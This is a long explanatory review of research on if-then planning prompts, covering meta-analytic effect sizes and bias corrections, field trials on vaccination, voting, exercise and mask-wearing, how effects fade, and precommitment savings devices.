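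The other kind, which later versions of the method include, is a regression. The analyst plots each study's effect against its standard error, a measure of imprecision that shrinks as studies grow. She then fits a line and extends it to a standard error of zero, which an infinitely large study would have. In the imaginary literature, the small trials have a standard error of 0.28 and an average effect of 0.69, and the large ones have 0.10 and 0.26. A straight line through these two points gives an estimated effect of almost zero, although the true effect is 0.15. If she uses the square of the standard error instead, the estimate is about 0.20. Since the first regression corrects too much and the second too little, there is good reason to average over several models.

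The Bayesian method may overcorrect, because small studies may find larger effects due to better treatment rather than bias. In a small study, an experimenter may sit with each student while the student writes out a plan three times and imagines carrying it out. A trial with thousands of people is more likely to send them a leaflet. A regression on study size treats the whole difference in effect as bias, so the estimate of 0.15 could be too low for a carefully made plan even if it is about right for a leaflet.

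A weaker objection is that the method initially gives a lot of probability to models with no effect, which pulls the average toward zero. This makes little difference with 642 studies, though it would matter with ten. Chou reports that the Bayesian analysis found "extreme evidence" for an effect, so the models without one must have ended up with almost no weight.

There is also a good case for a large correction. In 2020 Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson compared 15 meta-analyses in psychology with replications of the same effects, which several laboratories had run together and registered in advance. On average, the effects in the meta-analyses were almost three times as large as those in the replications. If the same ratio held for if-then plans, 0.36 would shrink to a little over 0.12. The Bayesian method also leads to a larger correction for some other topics. Maier and colleagues applied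 it in 2022 to nudges, which are small changes to how choices are presented, and concluded that no evidence for an effect remained.

A correction of only 0.01 seems too small given the strong evidence of bias, so the true average is probably closer to 0.15 than to 0.35. The average for behavior may be even lower. The Behavioral Scientist points out that 0.15 is the corrected estimate for all outcomes together, and that behavior had a lower average before correction. If bias inflated the behavioral results in the same proportion, their average of 0.27 would fall to about 0.11. It would fall less if the behavioral trials were larger than the laboratory studies, because bias distorts large trials less.

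### What the estimates mean for 100 people

An effect size is easier to judge as a number of people. In Sheeran's review of studies on exercise, condom use and cancer screening, about 53 of every 100 people who intended to act did so. We can estimate how many would act with a plan by assuming that readiness to act follows a bell curve, that people above a threshold act, and that a plan raises everyone's readiness by *d* standard deviations.

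| Estimate | *d* | Chance that a planner does better than a non-planner | People who act, out of 100 who intend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0 | 50% | 53 |
| 2006 average, 94 tests | 0.65 | 68% | 77 |
| Average of 642 tests, all outcomes | 0.36 | 60% | 67 |
| Behavior only, 301 tests | 0.27 | 58% | 64 |
| All outcomes, after Bayesian correction | 0.15 | 54% | 59 |

The estimated benefit has fallen from 24 extra people in every 100 to between 6 and 11. It is smaller when few people would act anyway. If 10 in 100 would act without a plan, an effect of 0.15 raises the number to 13 and an effect of 0.27 raises it to 16.

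### What makes the effect larger or smaller

The wording of a plan seems to matter. Across the 642 tests, according to Chou, plans in a true if-then format had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.29 for plans that only specified details such as a time and place. The wording was not randomly assigned across the studies, so they may have differed in other ways too. However, Chapman did randomly assign it in an experiment on eating fruit and vegetables, and the if-then format also did better there. A clinic that asks patients "When will you come?" can therefore expect a smaller effect than the research on if-then plans suggests.

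Plans had an average effect of 0.45 when people rehearsed them at least once and 0.33 when they never did. These differences can't be added together, because the studies that insisted on the if-then wording may also have been the ones that asked people to repeat it. The averages also aren't corrected for publication bias, so they are more useful for comparing ways of planning than for predicting results.

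As the theory predicts, Sheeran and colleagues also found larger effects among people who were highly motivated to reach the goal. *How to maximize implementation intention effects* describes a 2007 study by Webb, Christian and Armitage in which people low in conscientiousness gained a great deal from plans, while highly conscientious people gained nothing because they were already doing well. The two findings are compatible because being motivated is different from being organized, and plans most help people who want to act but usually don't.

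A similar pattern appears among children. Gawrilow and Gollwitzer gave children the goal of not pressing a key when a picture came with a sound, and some also received the plan "If I hear a tone, I will not press any key!" The plan helped children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), who find it hard to hold back, but not the other children.

Who writes the plan matters less, although designers of apps and health programs often assume that people follow a plan better if they wrote it themselves. Chou reports that plans with self-chosen cues showed no advantage in the 642 tests. In a 2009 trial by Armitage, people who wrote their own plans and people who were given one both cut their drinking, with no significant difference between the groups. A program can therefore offer ready-made plans, as long as the cue is something the user will encounter.

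The effect may also depend on the type of cue and response in the plan. Sheeran and colleagues sorted the cues in their review into types such as a time and place ("at eight o'clock in the kitchen") and a task juncture, a point where one activity gives way to another ("when I finish the report"). They also sorted the responses into types, such as ignoring something and saying something to oneself. A task juncture has a practical advantage over a clock time because it still arrives if the day runs late.

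The apparent benefit also depends on what the control group receives. Suppose 50% of people who get nothing go to the gym in a given week, compared with 54% of people who get a leaflet about exercise and 57% of people who get the same leaflet with a plan to fill in. The leaflet with the plan adds 7 percentage points compared with no contact, but the plan itself adds only 3. Laboratory studies usually give both groups the same goal, which makes the comparison fair. Field trials that compare planners with people who heard nothing measure the combined effect of the plan, a reminder and some attention.

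How researchers measure the outcome can matter as much. People who wrote a plan at an experimenter's request know which answer the experimenter wants when later asked how often they exercised. The control group feels less pressure to give that answer, so self-reports can show an effect even if both groups behaved alike. Official records avoid this problem. In Sheeran and Orbell's 2000 study of cervical screening, which The Behavioral Scientist describes, medical records showed that 92% of the women who planned how to make their appointment attended, compared with 69% of the others.

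That is a very large effect, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.9, and it was measured objectively rather than by self-report. But the study had only 114 women, so chance could have inflated the result. If half were in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 to 37 percentage points. Only half of those who were sent a questionnaire returned it, and both groups were already highly motivated. Chou notes that some large recent trials of planning booklets for cancer screening found no gain.

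### Eating, drinking and exercise

Plans seem to be better at adding a behavior than at removing one. In 2011, Adriaanse and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of eating and found an average effect of 0.51 for eating more healthy food and 0.29 for eating less unhealthy food. A planner therefore had about a 64% chance of doing better than a non-planner at, for example, eating fruit and vegetables, and a 58% chance at cutting down on snacks. A 2016 meta-analysis by other researchers found that experiments that changed people's attitudes also had larger effects on behaviors people were trying to increase than on those they were trying to reduce.

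This is probably because adding an apple to lunch takes one act at one moment, and a plan can easily specify both. Eating fewer snacks means responding differently every time a snack is within reach, often against a habit, and a lapse in the evening can undo an afternoon of restraint.

A 2023 meta-analysis by Cooke, McEwan and Norman found that if-then plans slightly reduced how much people drank in a week, but found no reliable effect on heavy episodic drinking, which means drinking a large amount on one occasion. This may be because someone can reduce her weekly total by skipping a glass of wine at home, where nobody is pressing her to drink. Heavy drinking usually happens in company, and after the third drink she may no longer care about the plan. The studies may also have been too few or too small to detect a modest benefit, so the null result doesn't show that plans never work for heavy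 drinking.

Chou puts the average effects on exercise in recent reviews at roughly 0.15 to 0.3, well below the 0.59 that the 2006 meta-analysis gave for health behaviors as a whole. A plan can prompt one session, but exercise has to be repeated, and each session takes time that other activities compete for.

Pro-environmental behavior includes both taking up new habits and giving up old ones. Holland's office workers used plans to replace one simple act, throwing things away, with another, recycling them. Rees and colleagues (2018) studied meat consumption, which is largely habitual, and describe if-then plans as an effective way to reduce it. These are individual studies, not averages, and given what happened to the average effect in other areas, it would be unwise to expect all green habits to change as readily.

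### Children, and plans combined with mental contrasting

Most research on planning has involved adults. Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026), in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, pooled 42 studies with 12,957 children whose average age was between 10 and 11. The average effect was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.41. (They used Hedges' *g*, which is *d* with a small adjustment for sample size.)

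Their review was a registered report, so the researchers submitted their methods for approval before they had results and couldn't choose whichever analysis gave the most interesting answer. They also searched for unpublished dissertations and asked other researchers for unpublished data. But registering a review can't undo bias in the studies it includes. The oldest of these dates from 1975, and many appeared long before researchers began registering their studies.

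When a study measured several outcomes, Breitwieser and Reinelt used the one closest to the action named in the plan. Their example is a child who plans to refuse cake and eat an apple instead. Researchers might count the apples she eats, weigh her, and ask whether she thinks of herself as a healthy eater, but Breitwieser and Reinelt would include only the apple count. This is the right way to test whether plans produce the planned action, but it means a school can learn little from the 0.31 about whether the children will be healthier, because eating more apples may not change their weight.

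Results varied widely between studies, and chance would not explain about 65% of that variation. In one experiment, Armitage and Sprigg found that a plan increased children's physical activity, while Higgins and Conner found no overall effect on whether children took up smoking. Effects were larger in studies of younger children and, in some analyses, of children with ADHD. Breitwieser and Reinelt conclude that plans help most when children's self-control is limited. This agrees with Gawrilow and Gollwitzer's experiment but is tentative, because Breitwieser and Reinelt examined 18 possible influences on the effect and had warned in advance that they would have little statistical power to detect them.

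Some programs combine if-then plans with mental contrasting, a technique in which people picture the outcome they want and then the main obstacle within themselves. That obstacle becomes the cue for the if-then plan. Gabriele Oettingen, the psychologist who developed mental contrasting, later presented the combination as WOOP, for wish, outcome, obstacle, plan. In a 2013 trial by Duckworth, Oettingen and colleagues, schoolchildren who learned the combined technique improved their grades, attendance and conduct. These results came from school records, which are better evidence than the children's own reports of how hard they had worked.

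In 2021, Wang, Wang and Gai pooled 24 tests of mental contrasting combined with if-then plans and found an average effect of about 0.34. The effect was larger when an experimenter guided people through the exercise (0.47) than when they followed written instructions (0.28). This gives some support to the argument that small, closely supervised studies really do have larger effects. The average is no higher than the 0.36 for if-then plans in general, so mental contrasting does not obviously add much. Only a trial that compared the combination with a plan alone could show what mental contrasting adds.

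### What to expect when someone counts

For a person designing a letter, an app or a health program, the figures for behavior are a better starting point than the famous 0.65. They can reasonably expect an effect between 0.1 and 0.3 for an action that people already intend to take and that someone else records. At the starting rate of 53%, that means 4 to 12 more people out of every 100 will act. An effect near 0.3 is plausible for a single, simple act with a cue that is hard to miss, when people write the plan in if-then form and rehearse it. An effect near 0.1 is more realistic for a mailed request to choose a date, and for attempts to break a habit.

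The size of the effect also determines how many people a trial needs. A trial needs about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 53% to 77%, the increase implied by the 2006 average. It needs about 1,100 in each group to have the same chance of detecting an increase from 53% to 59%. A pilot with 60 people in each group would usually miss a 6-point benefit, and if it did find a significant benefit, it would overstate the benefit as at least 17 points.

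## Planning prompts in field trials, and how long their effect lasts

Few laboratories can recruit the thousands of people needed to detect a benefit of a few percentage points. Employers and political campaigns already contact that many, and adding a few lines to a letter costs almost nothing. Field trials run through them usually test a planning prompt, which asks people to write down or say, without the if-then wording, when, where or how they will act.

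### Single acts

In the fall of 2009 a large utility company in the American Midwest offered its staff free flu shots at work. Milkman, Beshears and colleagues randomly assigned 3,272 employees who were over 50 or had a chronic illness to receive one of three letters (*Using implementation intentions prompts to enhance influenza vaccination rates*, 2011). All three gave the dates, times and place of the clinics. One also had a space for the employee to write the date they planned to go, and another had spaces for a date and a time. Nobody collected what the employees wrote or told them they were in a study, so they had no reason to try to please the researchers.

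Of the employees who received the plain letter, 33.1% got the shot at work. Asking for a date raised this by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.0 to 6.1. Asking for a date and a time raised it by 4.2 points (0.5 to 7.8), an effect size *d* of about 0.11. Milkman and colleagues note that testing two prompts made a positive result by chance more likely. A common correction for this requires a *p* value below 0.025, which the date-and-time result missed at 0.03.

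They also emphasize that vaccination rose with the specificity of the prompt, but the trial's design makes this hard to judge. Employees at workplaces with a one-day clinic had no date to choose, so the date-only letter went only to workplaces with clinics on several days. The date-and-time letter went to both kinds of workplace. It raised vaccination by 7.9 to 9.5 points at the one-day clinics, depending on the statistical model, but by only 1.7 to 4.3 points at the multi-day clinics, where the increase was not statistically significant. When people had several days to choose from, asking for a time may have added little to asking for a date.

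Milkman and colleagues suggest that a prompt helps most when the opportunity is brief. Someone who forgets about a one-day clinic can't go the next day, as she could if it ran all week. They had not predicted a difference between one-day and longer clinics, and workplaces with one-day clinics may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, the idea fits Sheeran and Webb's view that people most often miss opportunities that are brief or rare.

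Most of the extra shots went to people who would not otherwise have been vaccinated. Insurance claims, available for 2,629 employees, showed who had been vaccinated elsewhere. In this group the date-and-time prompt raised vaccination at work by 6.0 points and vaccination anywhere by 5.5 points, so only about half a point came from people who would otherwise have gone to a doctor or pharmacy. Earlier research cited by Milkman and colleagues found that a reminder letter alone raises vaccination by an average of 8 points. The prompt added about half that amount to the letter's effect, at no extra cost.

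Voting also happens once, on a fixed day. *Do You Have a Voting Plan?* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2010) reports an experiment with 287,228 people during the 2008 presidential election. Turnout was 43.8% among people assigned to a phone call that helped them plan how they would vote, and 42.9% in the control group. This intention-to-treat effect is only 0.9 percentage points because most people never spoke to a caller. The effect was 4.1 points among those the callers reached, which implies that they reached about 22% of their list.

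A standard call encouraging people to vote had no significant effect, and neither did a call asking them to predict whether they would. The planning call therefore seems to have done more than remind people of the election. Unlike the flu letters, however, it also had people describe their plans to a stranger, which may have made them feel obliged to follow through.

The planning call raised turnout by 9.1 points among people who were the only eligible voter in their household. The magazine The Psychologist reports that it had no effect in households with several eligible voters. Nickerson and Rogers think that people who live with other voters had already discussed when and where they would vote, so they already had a plan. This is plausible, but people who live alone also differ in age, income and how often they move. *Implementation Intentions, Information, and Voter Turnout*, which reports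 a later experiment, describes the 2010 result as largely unreplicated.

Goldstein, Imai and colleagues (2008), in *Nudging Turnout*, ran experiments during the German federal election of 2005 and the American midterms of 2006. Simply asking people whether they intended to vote increased turnout if they could vote over a period of time or if a single election day was only days away, but not if it was months away. A trial that asks its control group about their intentions may therefore understate a plan's effect compared with no contact, and the size of the error may depend on how soon people have to act.

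Sheeran and Orbell (2000), in *Using implementation intentions to increase attendance for cervical cancer screening*, found the largest effect in a trial of this kind, a 23-point rise in attendance at a single medical practice in rural England. The rise was more than five times that from the flu prompt, but the trial was far smaller. Orbell, Campbell and Weller, in *Promoting volitional self-efficacy to uptake colorectal cancer screening using implementation intentions*, describe the results of planning trials across types of screening as mixed.

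### Repeated acts

A 2016 trial at a private gym tested whether a planning prompt would help people with a repeated activity. The researchers emailed a survey to 1,210 members, and 877 completed it for $20. Half of the members had to mark the day and hour of each visit they planned over the next two weeks, and could have the visits sent to them as calendar appointments. The others marked the visits they remembered making in the previous two weeks. The gym's check-in system then recorded who came.

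The planners averaged 2.3 visits and the others 2.6. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.71 fewer visits for the planners to 0.11 more. The trial was large enough to rule out even a small positive effect of *d* = 0.15. Visits in the two weeks before the trial had a standard deviation of about 3.1, so an effect of that size would have meant about half an extra visit.

Nine in ten members planned at least one visit, and planners were more than twice as likely to come on a day they had planned as on any other day. This difference does not show that planning increased visits, because the control group came just as often without plans. The planners had probably chosen days on which they were likely to come anyway, or had moved a visit from one day to another.

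Members also planned far too many visits, seven on average. Several plans for the same goal can weaken each other, and falling behind quickly may have discouraged people. Forgetting was probably not the main problem, because members who used an online calendar, which could send reminders, did not benefit either.

Unlike the prompt at the gym, *Theory-based Trial to Promote Uptake and Sustained Use of Face Coverings* (Armitage, Keyworth and colleagues, 2023) used the if-then form. The trial involved 7,835 British adults in the spring of 2022, when the law no longer required masks. About half of them completed a volitional help sheet, a list from which people choose the parts of their plan. The if-part was always "If I am tempted not to wear a face covering consistently", and they could link it to up to ten responses, such as putting reminders around the home or seeking out someone who would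 encourage them.

Six months later, mask-wearing had declined in both groups. At work it fell from about 15% of the time to 10%, on public transport from 38% to 25%, and in indoor leisure settings from 10% to 8%. The decline on public transport was 1.2 points smaller among planners, but the confidence interval ran from −1.3 to 3.8. At work and in leisure settings, planners did no better than the other group.

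A non-significant result may only mean that a study was too small, so Armitage and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors. Their Bayes factor was the probability of the results if plans produce roughly a 10% improvement, divided by the probability of the same results if plans do nothing. They counted anything below 0.33 as moderate evidence for no effect and anything above 3 as moderate evidence for an effect. The Bayes factor was 0.07 for work, which means the results were about 14 times as probable if plans did nothing, and 0.03 for leisure settings.

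On public transport the Bayes factor was 0.33, right at the boundary between inconclusive evidence and evidence for no effect, and Armitage and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. Their lay summary nevertheless describes "a small positive effect" there, which is too generous, because a factor of 0.33 if anything favors no effect by three to one.

### Single acts or better plans?

Prompts worked in some of these trials and not in others, perhaps because plans suit acts that people have to do only once, or because the loose wording of most prompts is too weak to change a routine.

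| Act | Kind of plan | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flu shot | Date and time | 3,272 | 4.2 points more |
| One vote | Plan made on the phone | 287,228 | 0.9 points more as assigned, 4.1 among those reached |
| One screening appointment | How to make the appointment | 114 | 23 points more |
| Gym visits over two weeks | Day and hour of each visit | 877 | No increase |
| Wearing a mask over six months | If-then plan | 7,835 | No reliable difference |

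The wording of the prompts does not explain the results, since loose prompts increased flu shots and voting while if-then plans had no reliable effect on mask-wearing. The difference between single and repeated acts fits all five trials, but that is a small number, and the two trials of repeated acts had other weaknesses. In the mask-wearing trial, the cue was the temptation to leave the mask off, which may never arise for someone who boards a bus without thinking about masks. Some responses on the help sheet, such as telling oneself that society was changing, were also only loosely connected to putting on a mask.

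The participants were also not strongly motivated to wear masks in the first place. On average, they rated their motivation at under 4 out of 10 for work and about 5.4 for public transport. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who firmly intend to wear a mask.

Other studies have found that plans help with repeated acts. Holland's office workers were still recycling after two months. A 2002 exercise experiment by Milne, Orbell and Sheeran, with 248 participants, mostly young adults, produced some of the strongest evidence that planning increases physical activity. But participants planned a single session, and the experiment relied on their own reports over two weeks. Vieira da Silva, São-João and colleagues (2018) reviewed 13 trials in *Impact of implementation intentions on physical activity practice in adults*, and all of them also relied on self-reports. The gym trial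 may have found no effect partly because a check-in system recorded visits, so participants could not exaggerate them.

The most important factor is probably whether someone who misses the planned time also loses the chance to act. This would explain why the flu prompt worked better at one-day clinics, even though every employee needed only one shot. If so, prompts could also help with repeated acts when each opportunity is brief. A gym member can put off a workout if the gym is open until eleven, but she can't put off a class that meets only on Thursdays at six. A trial could test this by randomly assigning people to plan for a weekly class or for open gym hours, with half of each group using the if-then form.

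### Why a plan stops working

Suppose a man plans in January, "If it is dry when I leave for work, then I will walk." He walks on most dry days for a month, but by June he always takes the bus. He may have forgotten the plan. Or he may remember it, but the cue no longer prompts him to walk, because he has moved too far from work or now leaves in too much of a hurry to notice the weather. Or he may have lost interest in getting fitter.

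Prospective memory is the ability to remember to carry out a delayed intention. *Prospective Memory Training in Older Adults* (Tse, Cao and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheme by Kliegel and colleagues that divides the process into forming an intention, retaining it, initiating the action and carrying it out. If the man cannot say what his plan was, he has failed to retain it. If he can recite the plan when asked but does not think of it on a dry morning, he has failed to initiate the action. The scheme has no phase for a change of mind because it assumes that he still wants to act.

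A researcher who only counts a person's walks will see the same decline whether the person has forgotten his plan, lost his cue or stopped wanting to be fitter. He can rehearse a forgotten plan. If his cue has disappeared, he needs a new one, such as getting off the bus two stops early. Neither remedy is likely to help if he no longer wants to be fitter, and he may have good reasons for giving up.

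The mask trial is the clearest case of fading motivation. Between spring and fall, the average rating of motivation to wear a mask on public transport fell from about 5.4 to 4.6 out of 10, while people still felt nearly as able to wear one as before. Reported infections had also fallen. Armitage and colleagues suggest that repeating the plan might have helped. It might have helped people who had forgotten their plans, but the questionnaires did not measure whether people remembered them. A second plan would not have helped people who had stopped caring about masks.

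Gym members who made plans came on 35% of their first planned days and 27% of their third. This is weak evidence that the plans' effect faded within days, because people who planned at least three visits may have differed from the rest. If the decline was real, two weeks seems too short for members to have lost interest in exercise, and they could hardly have missed the cue, which was a date and an hour. They may have found it easier to predict their free time for earlier dates than for later ones.

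### Comparing short studies with long ones

Most evidence on how the effect fades comes from reviews that compare studies with different lengths of follow-up. In 2013, Bélanger-Gravel, Godin and Amireault found that plans increased physical activity by an average of 0.31 standard deviations just after the intervention and 0.24 at later follow-ups. The size of the effect did not vary significantly with the length of the study. Taken at face value, the averages suggest that about three quarters of the benefit remained at follow-up.

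The effect of plans to drink less seems to fade faster. *The effect of forming implementation intentions on alcohol consumption* (Cooke, McEwan and Norman, 2022) reviewed studies that followed people for one to 24 weeks. People who made plans cut their weekly drinking by an average of 0.14 standard deviations more than others did, and this benefit shrank by about 0.02 for each extra week of follow-up. When Cooke and colleagues adjusted for who took part and whether they made their plans on paper or online, the benefit shrank by about 0.01 a week.

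This estimate depends heavily on the only study that lasted 24 weeks. That study tested students who planned online, and students benefited less from plans on average than people outside universities, so a fairer comparison is with the four other studies of weekly drinking in which students planned online. After one week, planners had cut their drinking by about a quarter of a standard deviation more than other students. Their average advantage was 0.14 standard deviations after two weeks and 0.03 after four. After 24 weeks, planners were doing worse than the others by 0.16 standard deviations.

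These figures fall steadily, which makes them better evidence of decay than the overall trend, but they come from five separate studies with different students and instructions. Decay alone cannot explain the last figure. People who forget their plan should drink as much as everyone else, and there is no obvious reason they would drink more. Chance, or some other difference between the groups, must account for part of it.

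Breitwieser and Reinelt expected the effect of children's plans to be weaker in studies that measured it later, but found no significant decline. They advise caution because 35 studies measured the outcome within 24 hours. A few studies had follow-ups of up to four years, but these usually had children make their plans again in later sessions, so they can't show how long the effect of a single plan lasts.

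Comparing short studies with long ones is weak evidence of how long the effect of planning lasts, even when there are plenty of both, because their participants usually differ. Suppose the effect always halves in six months. One team studies heart patients, who have a strong reason to exercise, and whose plans have an effect of 0.40 at first and 0.20 six months later, when the team measures it. Another team studies students and measures an effect of 0.20 the day after they make their plans. A reviewer comparing the two results would see no decay, although the patients had lost half their benefit. If the students had been in the long study and the patients in the short one, the reviewer would have compared 0.10 with 0.40 and concluded that the effect fades much faster than it does.

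Long studies have two other problems. Researchers may be more willing to pay for a long follow-up if the early results look good. People also drop out, and those who remain may be the ones who kept to their plans. Armitage and colleagues handled dropout by counting everyone who left as unchanged. This prevents the most committed people from making the plan look more effective than it was, but it also shrinks any real difference between the groups.

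To measure decay, researchers need to follow the same planners and the same control group over time and see whether the gap between them narrows. They need a control group because behavior can change for other reasons, as mask-wearing did. Breitwieser and Reinelt came close to this with ten results for which the original studies included a later measurement. They recalculated the average, substituting later measurements for the first ones in every possible combination, and it rose slightly, from 0.31 to 0.34. This is evidence against rapid decay, but it covers only ten of 52 results, and the later measurements came on average only about 110 days after the first.

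### Renewing the plan

If plans fade because people forget them, making the plan again should restore the effect. Researchers call this a booster. Chapman and Armitage (2010), in *Evidence that boosters augment the long-term impact of implementation intentions*, tested one with 650 people who were trying to eat more fruit and vegetables. They randomly assigned people to six conditions, including two kinds of control group, and followed them for six months. Some people planned only at the start, and others planned again after three months.

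Chapman and Armitage measured fruit and vegetable intake with a single question. People who made one plan reported eating more over the first three months, but the gain did not last six months. Those who made a second plan at three months were still eating more at six. Neither control group changed. Because the study followed the same people throughout, it is much better evidence of decay than a comparison between reviews, and it suggests that a second plan can prevent that decay.

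On Chapman and Armitage's other measure, a food-frequency questionnaire that asks how often people eat each of a long list of foods, plans had no effect at any point. Planners may have exaggerated on the single question, though Chapman and Armitage checked for this and found no sign of it. Alternatively, the longer questionnaire may have been too imprecise. With about 108 people in each condition, a comparison between two conditions has a confidence interval of roughly ±0.27 in *d*, so it could easily miss a small effect. An objective measure, such as a blood test for nutrients found in fruit and vegetables, would have helped to show which result was right.

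In reviews of exercise trials, plans also tended to work better when they were renewed. Vieira da Silva and colleagues found an average effect of 0.15 across 11 trials, which was not significant (−0.01 to 0.31). In the trials that reinforced the plans with meetings, phone calls or text messages, the average was 0.25 (0.05 to 0.45). These trials made up 61% of the weight in the overall average, so the effect in the others must have been close to zero.

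But the trials did not assign reinforcement at random, and many of those that used it involved patients with heart disease, diabetes or a spinal cord injury, who may have been more motivated than other people. A phone call from a nurse also provides encouragement and attention, which may help people become more active with or without a plan. These trials are therefore weaker evidence for boosters than the experiment on fruit and vegetables, which compared one plan with two. For a clinic choosing a program, though, it may not matter which part of the call works.

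The longest trials of repeated plans aimed to stop schoolchildren from starting to smoke. In an early study, Higgins and Conner had children make a plan and checked two months later whether they had started. Only three of the 53 children in the control group had started, so there was little smoking for a plan to prevent. Conner and Higgins later had children renew their plans in repeated sessions, as did Conner and colleagues in a 2019 trial that randomly assigned groups of pupils rather than individuals. Armitage and colleagues count the 2019 trial as evidence that repeated plans are particularly effective, and Breitwieser and Reinelt think the repetition probably helped the effects last.

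Renewing the plan makes sense for smoking because a child may first make it years before anyone offers her a cigarette. But the 2019 program combined the plans with anti-smoking messages, which may have strengthened the children's wish not to smoke. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers would have to give every child the same messages and have some plan once and others every few months.

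A booster can help someone revise a plan as well as remember it. Latimer and colleagues, who worked with people with spinal cord injuries, recommended updating plans during follow-up calls as people's lives changed. Before showing someone her old plan, a program could ask her to write it down from memory, say how often its cue has come up, and rate how much she still wants to reach the goal. If she has forgotten the plan, she can write it out and rehearse it again. If the cue has stopped coming up, she can choose another, and if she no longer wants to reach the goal, the program can stop sending reminders.

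## Precommitment: binding a later choice in advance

Someone who suspects that she will stop wanting to act on her intention can use a precommitment device, which removes a later option or attaches a penalty to it. If she tends to raid her savings, she can put them in an account that the bank will not open until December. If she wants to be sure of going to the gym on Monday, she can give a friend $50 to keep unless she goes. An if-then plan such as "If it is seven o'clock on Monday, then I will go to the gym" does neither, so she can still stay in bed without penalty.

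### Ulysses and the economists

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. They release him once the ship is out of earshot. Ulysses assumes that he will change his mind, so he has himself restrained in advance instead of trying to strengthen his resolve.

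Robert Strotz brought the problem into economics in 1955. He showed that someone who gives too much weight to the near future will abandon her plans even if she learns nothing new. If she foresees this, she can either bind herself or make only plans she will still want to carry out later.

Thomas Schelling, known for his work on threats and promises between hostile states, saw self-control as a similar contest between a person's earlier and later selves. One of his examples was a clinic in Denver where people addicted to cocaine wrote letters confessing their addiction. The clinic would mail the letter if a test showed that the writer had used cocaine again.

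The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He later warned that much apparent self-binding is one group binding another, as when the framers of a constitution limit what later majorities can do.

### The present-bias model

Economists usually explain the change of mind with a number between 0 and 1 called β (beta). In the model that David Laibson, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin developed in the 1990s, a person counts immediate payoffs in full and multiplies all later ones by β. A lower β means a stronger present bias.

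Suppose a woman has a β of 0.6, and a task will take 5 units of effort tomorrow and bring her 8 units of benefit the day after. Today the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so she counts both at 0.6 of their size. The task is worth 0.6 × (8 − 5) = 1.8 to her, and she sincerely intends to do it. Tomorrow the effort counts in full, but the benefit still counts at only 0.6 of its size, so the task is worth −5 + 0.6 × 8 = −0.2 and she drops it.

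Steady impatience would not produce this reversal. If she valued each day at 0.6 of the day before, the task would be worth −5 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.36 = −0.12 today and −0.2 tomorrow, and she would never have intended to do it.

A deposit can keep her to her intention. Suppose she hands over money today and will lose it the day after tomorrow unless she has done the task. When she decides tomorrow, she will count that loss at 0.6 of its size, so the deposit works only if it is more than 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. If she would lose the money as soon as she gave up, any deposit over 0.2 would be enough.

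To choose the right deposit, she has to know her own β. Suppose she thinks it is 0.61, but it is actually 0.60. She expects to value the task tomorrow at −5 + 0.61 × 8 = −0.12, and calculates that a deposit of 0.20 would be enough to make her do it. She stakes 0.25 to be safe. But when tomorrow comes, she values the task at −0.20, and losing the deposit the day after counts as a loss of only 0.15. She therefore skips the task and forfeits the deposit, which leaves her worse off than if nobody had offered it to her.

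She would have lost less if she had overestimated her β by more. Anyone with a β above 5/8 (0.625) does the task without a deposit, so if she had thought hers was 0.7, she would have staked nothing and lost only the benefit of the task. In this model, deposits harm people who know they have a problem but underestimate it.

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, adds bad luck to the model. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that illness will prevent the woman from doing the task, so that she loses her deposit even if she intends to do it. With a β of 0.6 she needs a deposit of only about 0.34, so the risk hardly matters. With a β of 0.2 she would need more than 17. Losing 17 one time in five costs 3.4 on average, which is more than the average net benefit of 2.4 from completing the task four times in five, so she will refuse if she knows her own β. The people with the worst self-control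 may therefore be right to turn a deposit down, while those who accept may include many who have deposited too little.

### Locked savings accounts

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested a savings account that clients could not withdraw from until they reached a date or total they had chosen. A rural bank in the Philippines offered it to some of its clients. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction on withdrawals was its only attraction. The researchers surveyed 1,777 existing or former clients and randomly assigned 842 to be offered the account. A second group got a visit encouraging them to save in the usual way, and a third got no visit.

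The bank made the offer to 710 people, and 202 of them (28%) opened an account. After a year, balances in the whole group assigned to the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the group with no visit. This difference was 81% of what clients had held in the bank at the start, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −67 to 890 pesos. Compared with the group that was only encouraged to save, the gain was 288 pesos and could also easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that the offer made people more likely to increase their savings at all, by 10 percentage points compared with no visit and by 6 points compared with encouragement alone.

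The 411 pesos is an intention-to-treat effect, averaged over everyone offered the account. If the offer did nothing for people who didn't open an account, the effect on the 24% who opened one was about 1,700 pesos. That estimate is probably too high, because the bank's representatives also urged people to save when they visited, and some who refused the account may have taken the advice.

Half of those who opened an account never deposited anything after the opening 100 pesos. Of the 62 who had locked their money until they reached a chosen total, only six reached it within a year. The lock prevented withdrawals, but it didn't address the problem of the many clients who made no further deposits.

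John, working with another bank in the same region, tested an account that dealt with this problem. Clients committed to regular deposits and chose a penalty, payable to charity, for falling behind. Of the 913 people in the trial, half were offered this account and a quarter were offered a locked account like the earlier one. Everyone, including the control group, made a savings plan with a bank representative and received a free ordinary account.

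Clients accepted the locked account more often (42%) than the installment account (27%). But the offer of installments raised bank savings by an average of 429 pesos by the client's goal date, compared with 148 pesos for the offer of a lock. The control group saved 27 pesos. This comparison supports binding the particular act that people fail to carry out, which here was making deposits.

The installment account also did more harm. Of every 100 people who received the offer, about 27 accepted it. Of those, 12 completed their plan and 15 defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. More than half of the defaulters stopped right after opening the account, so they paid the penalty and had saved almost nothing.

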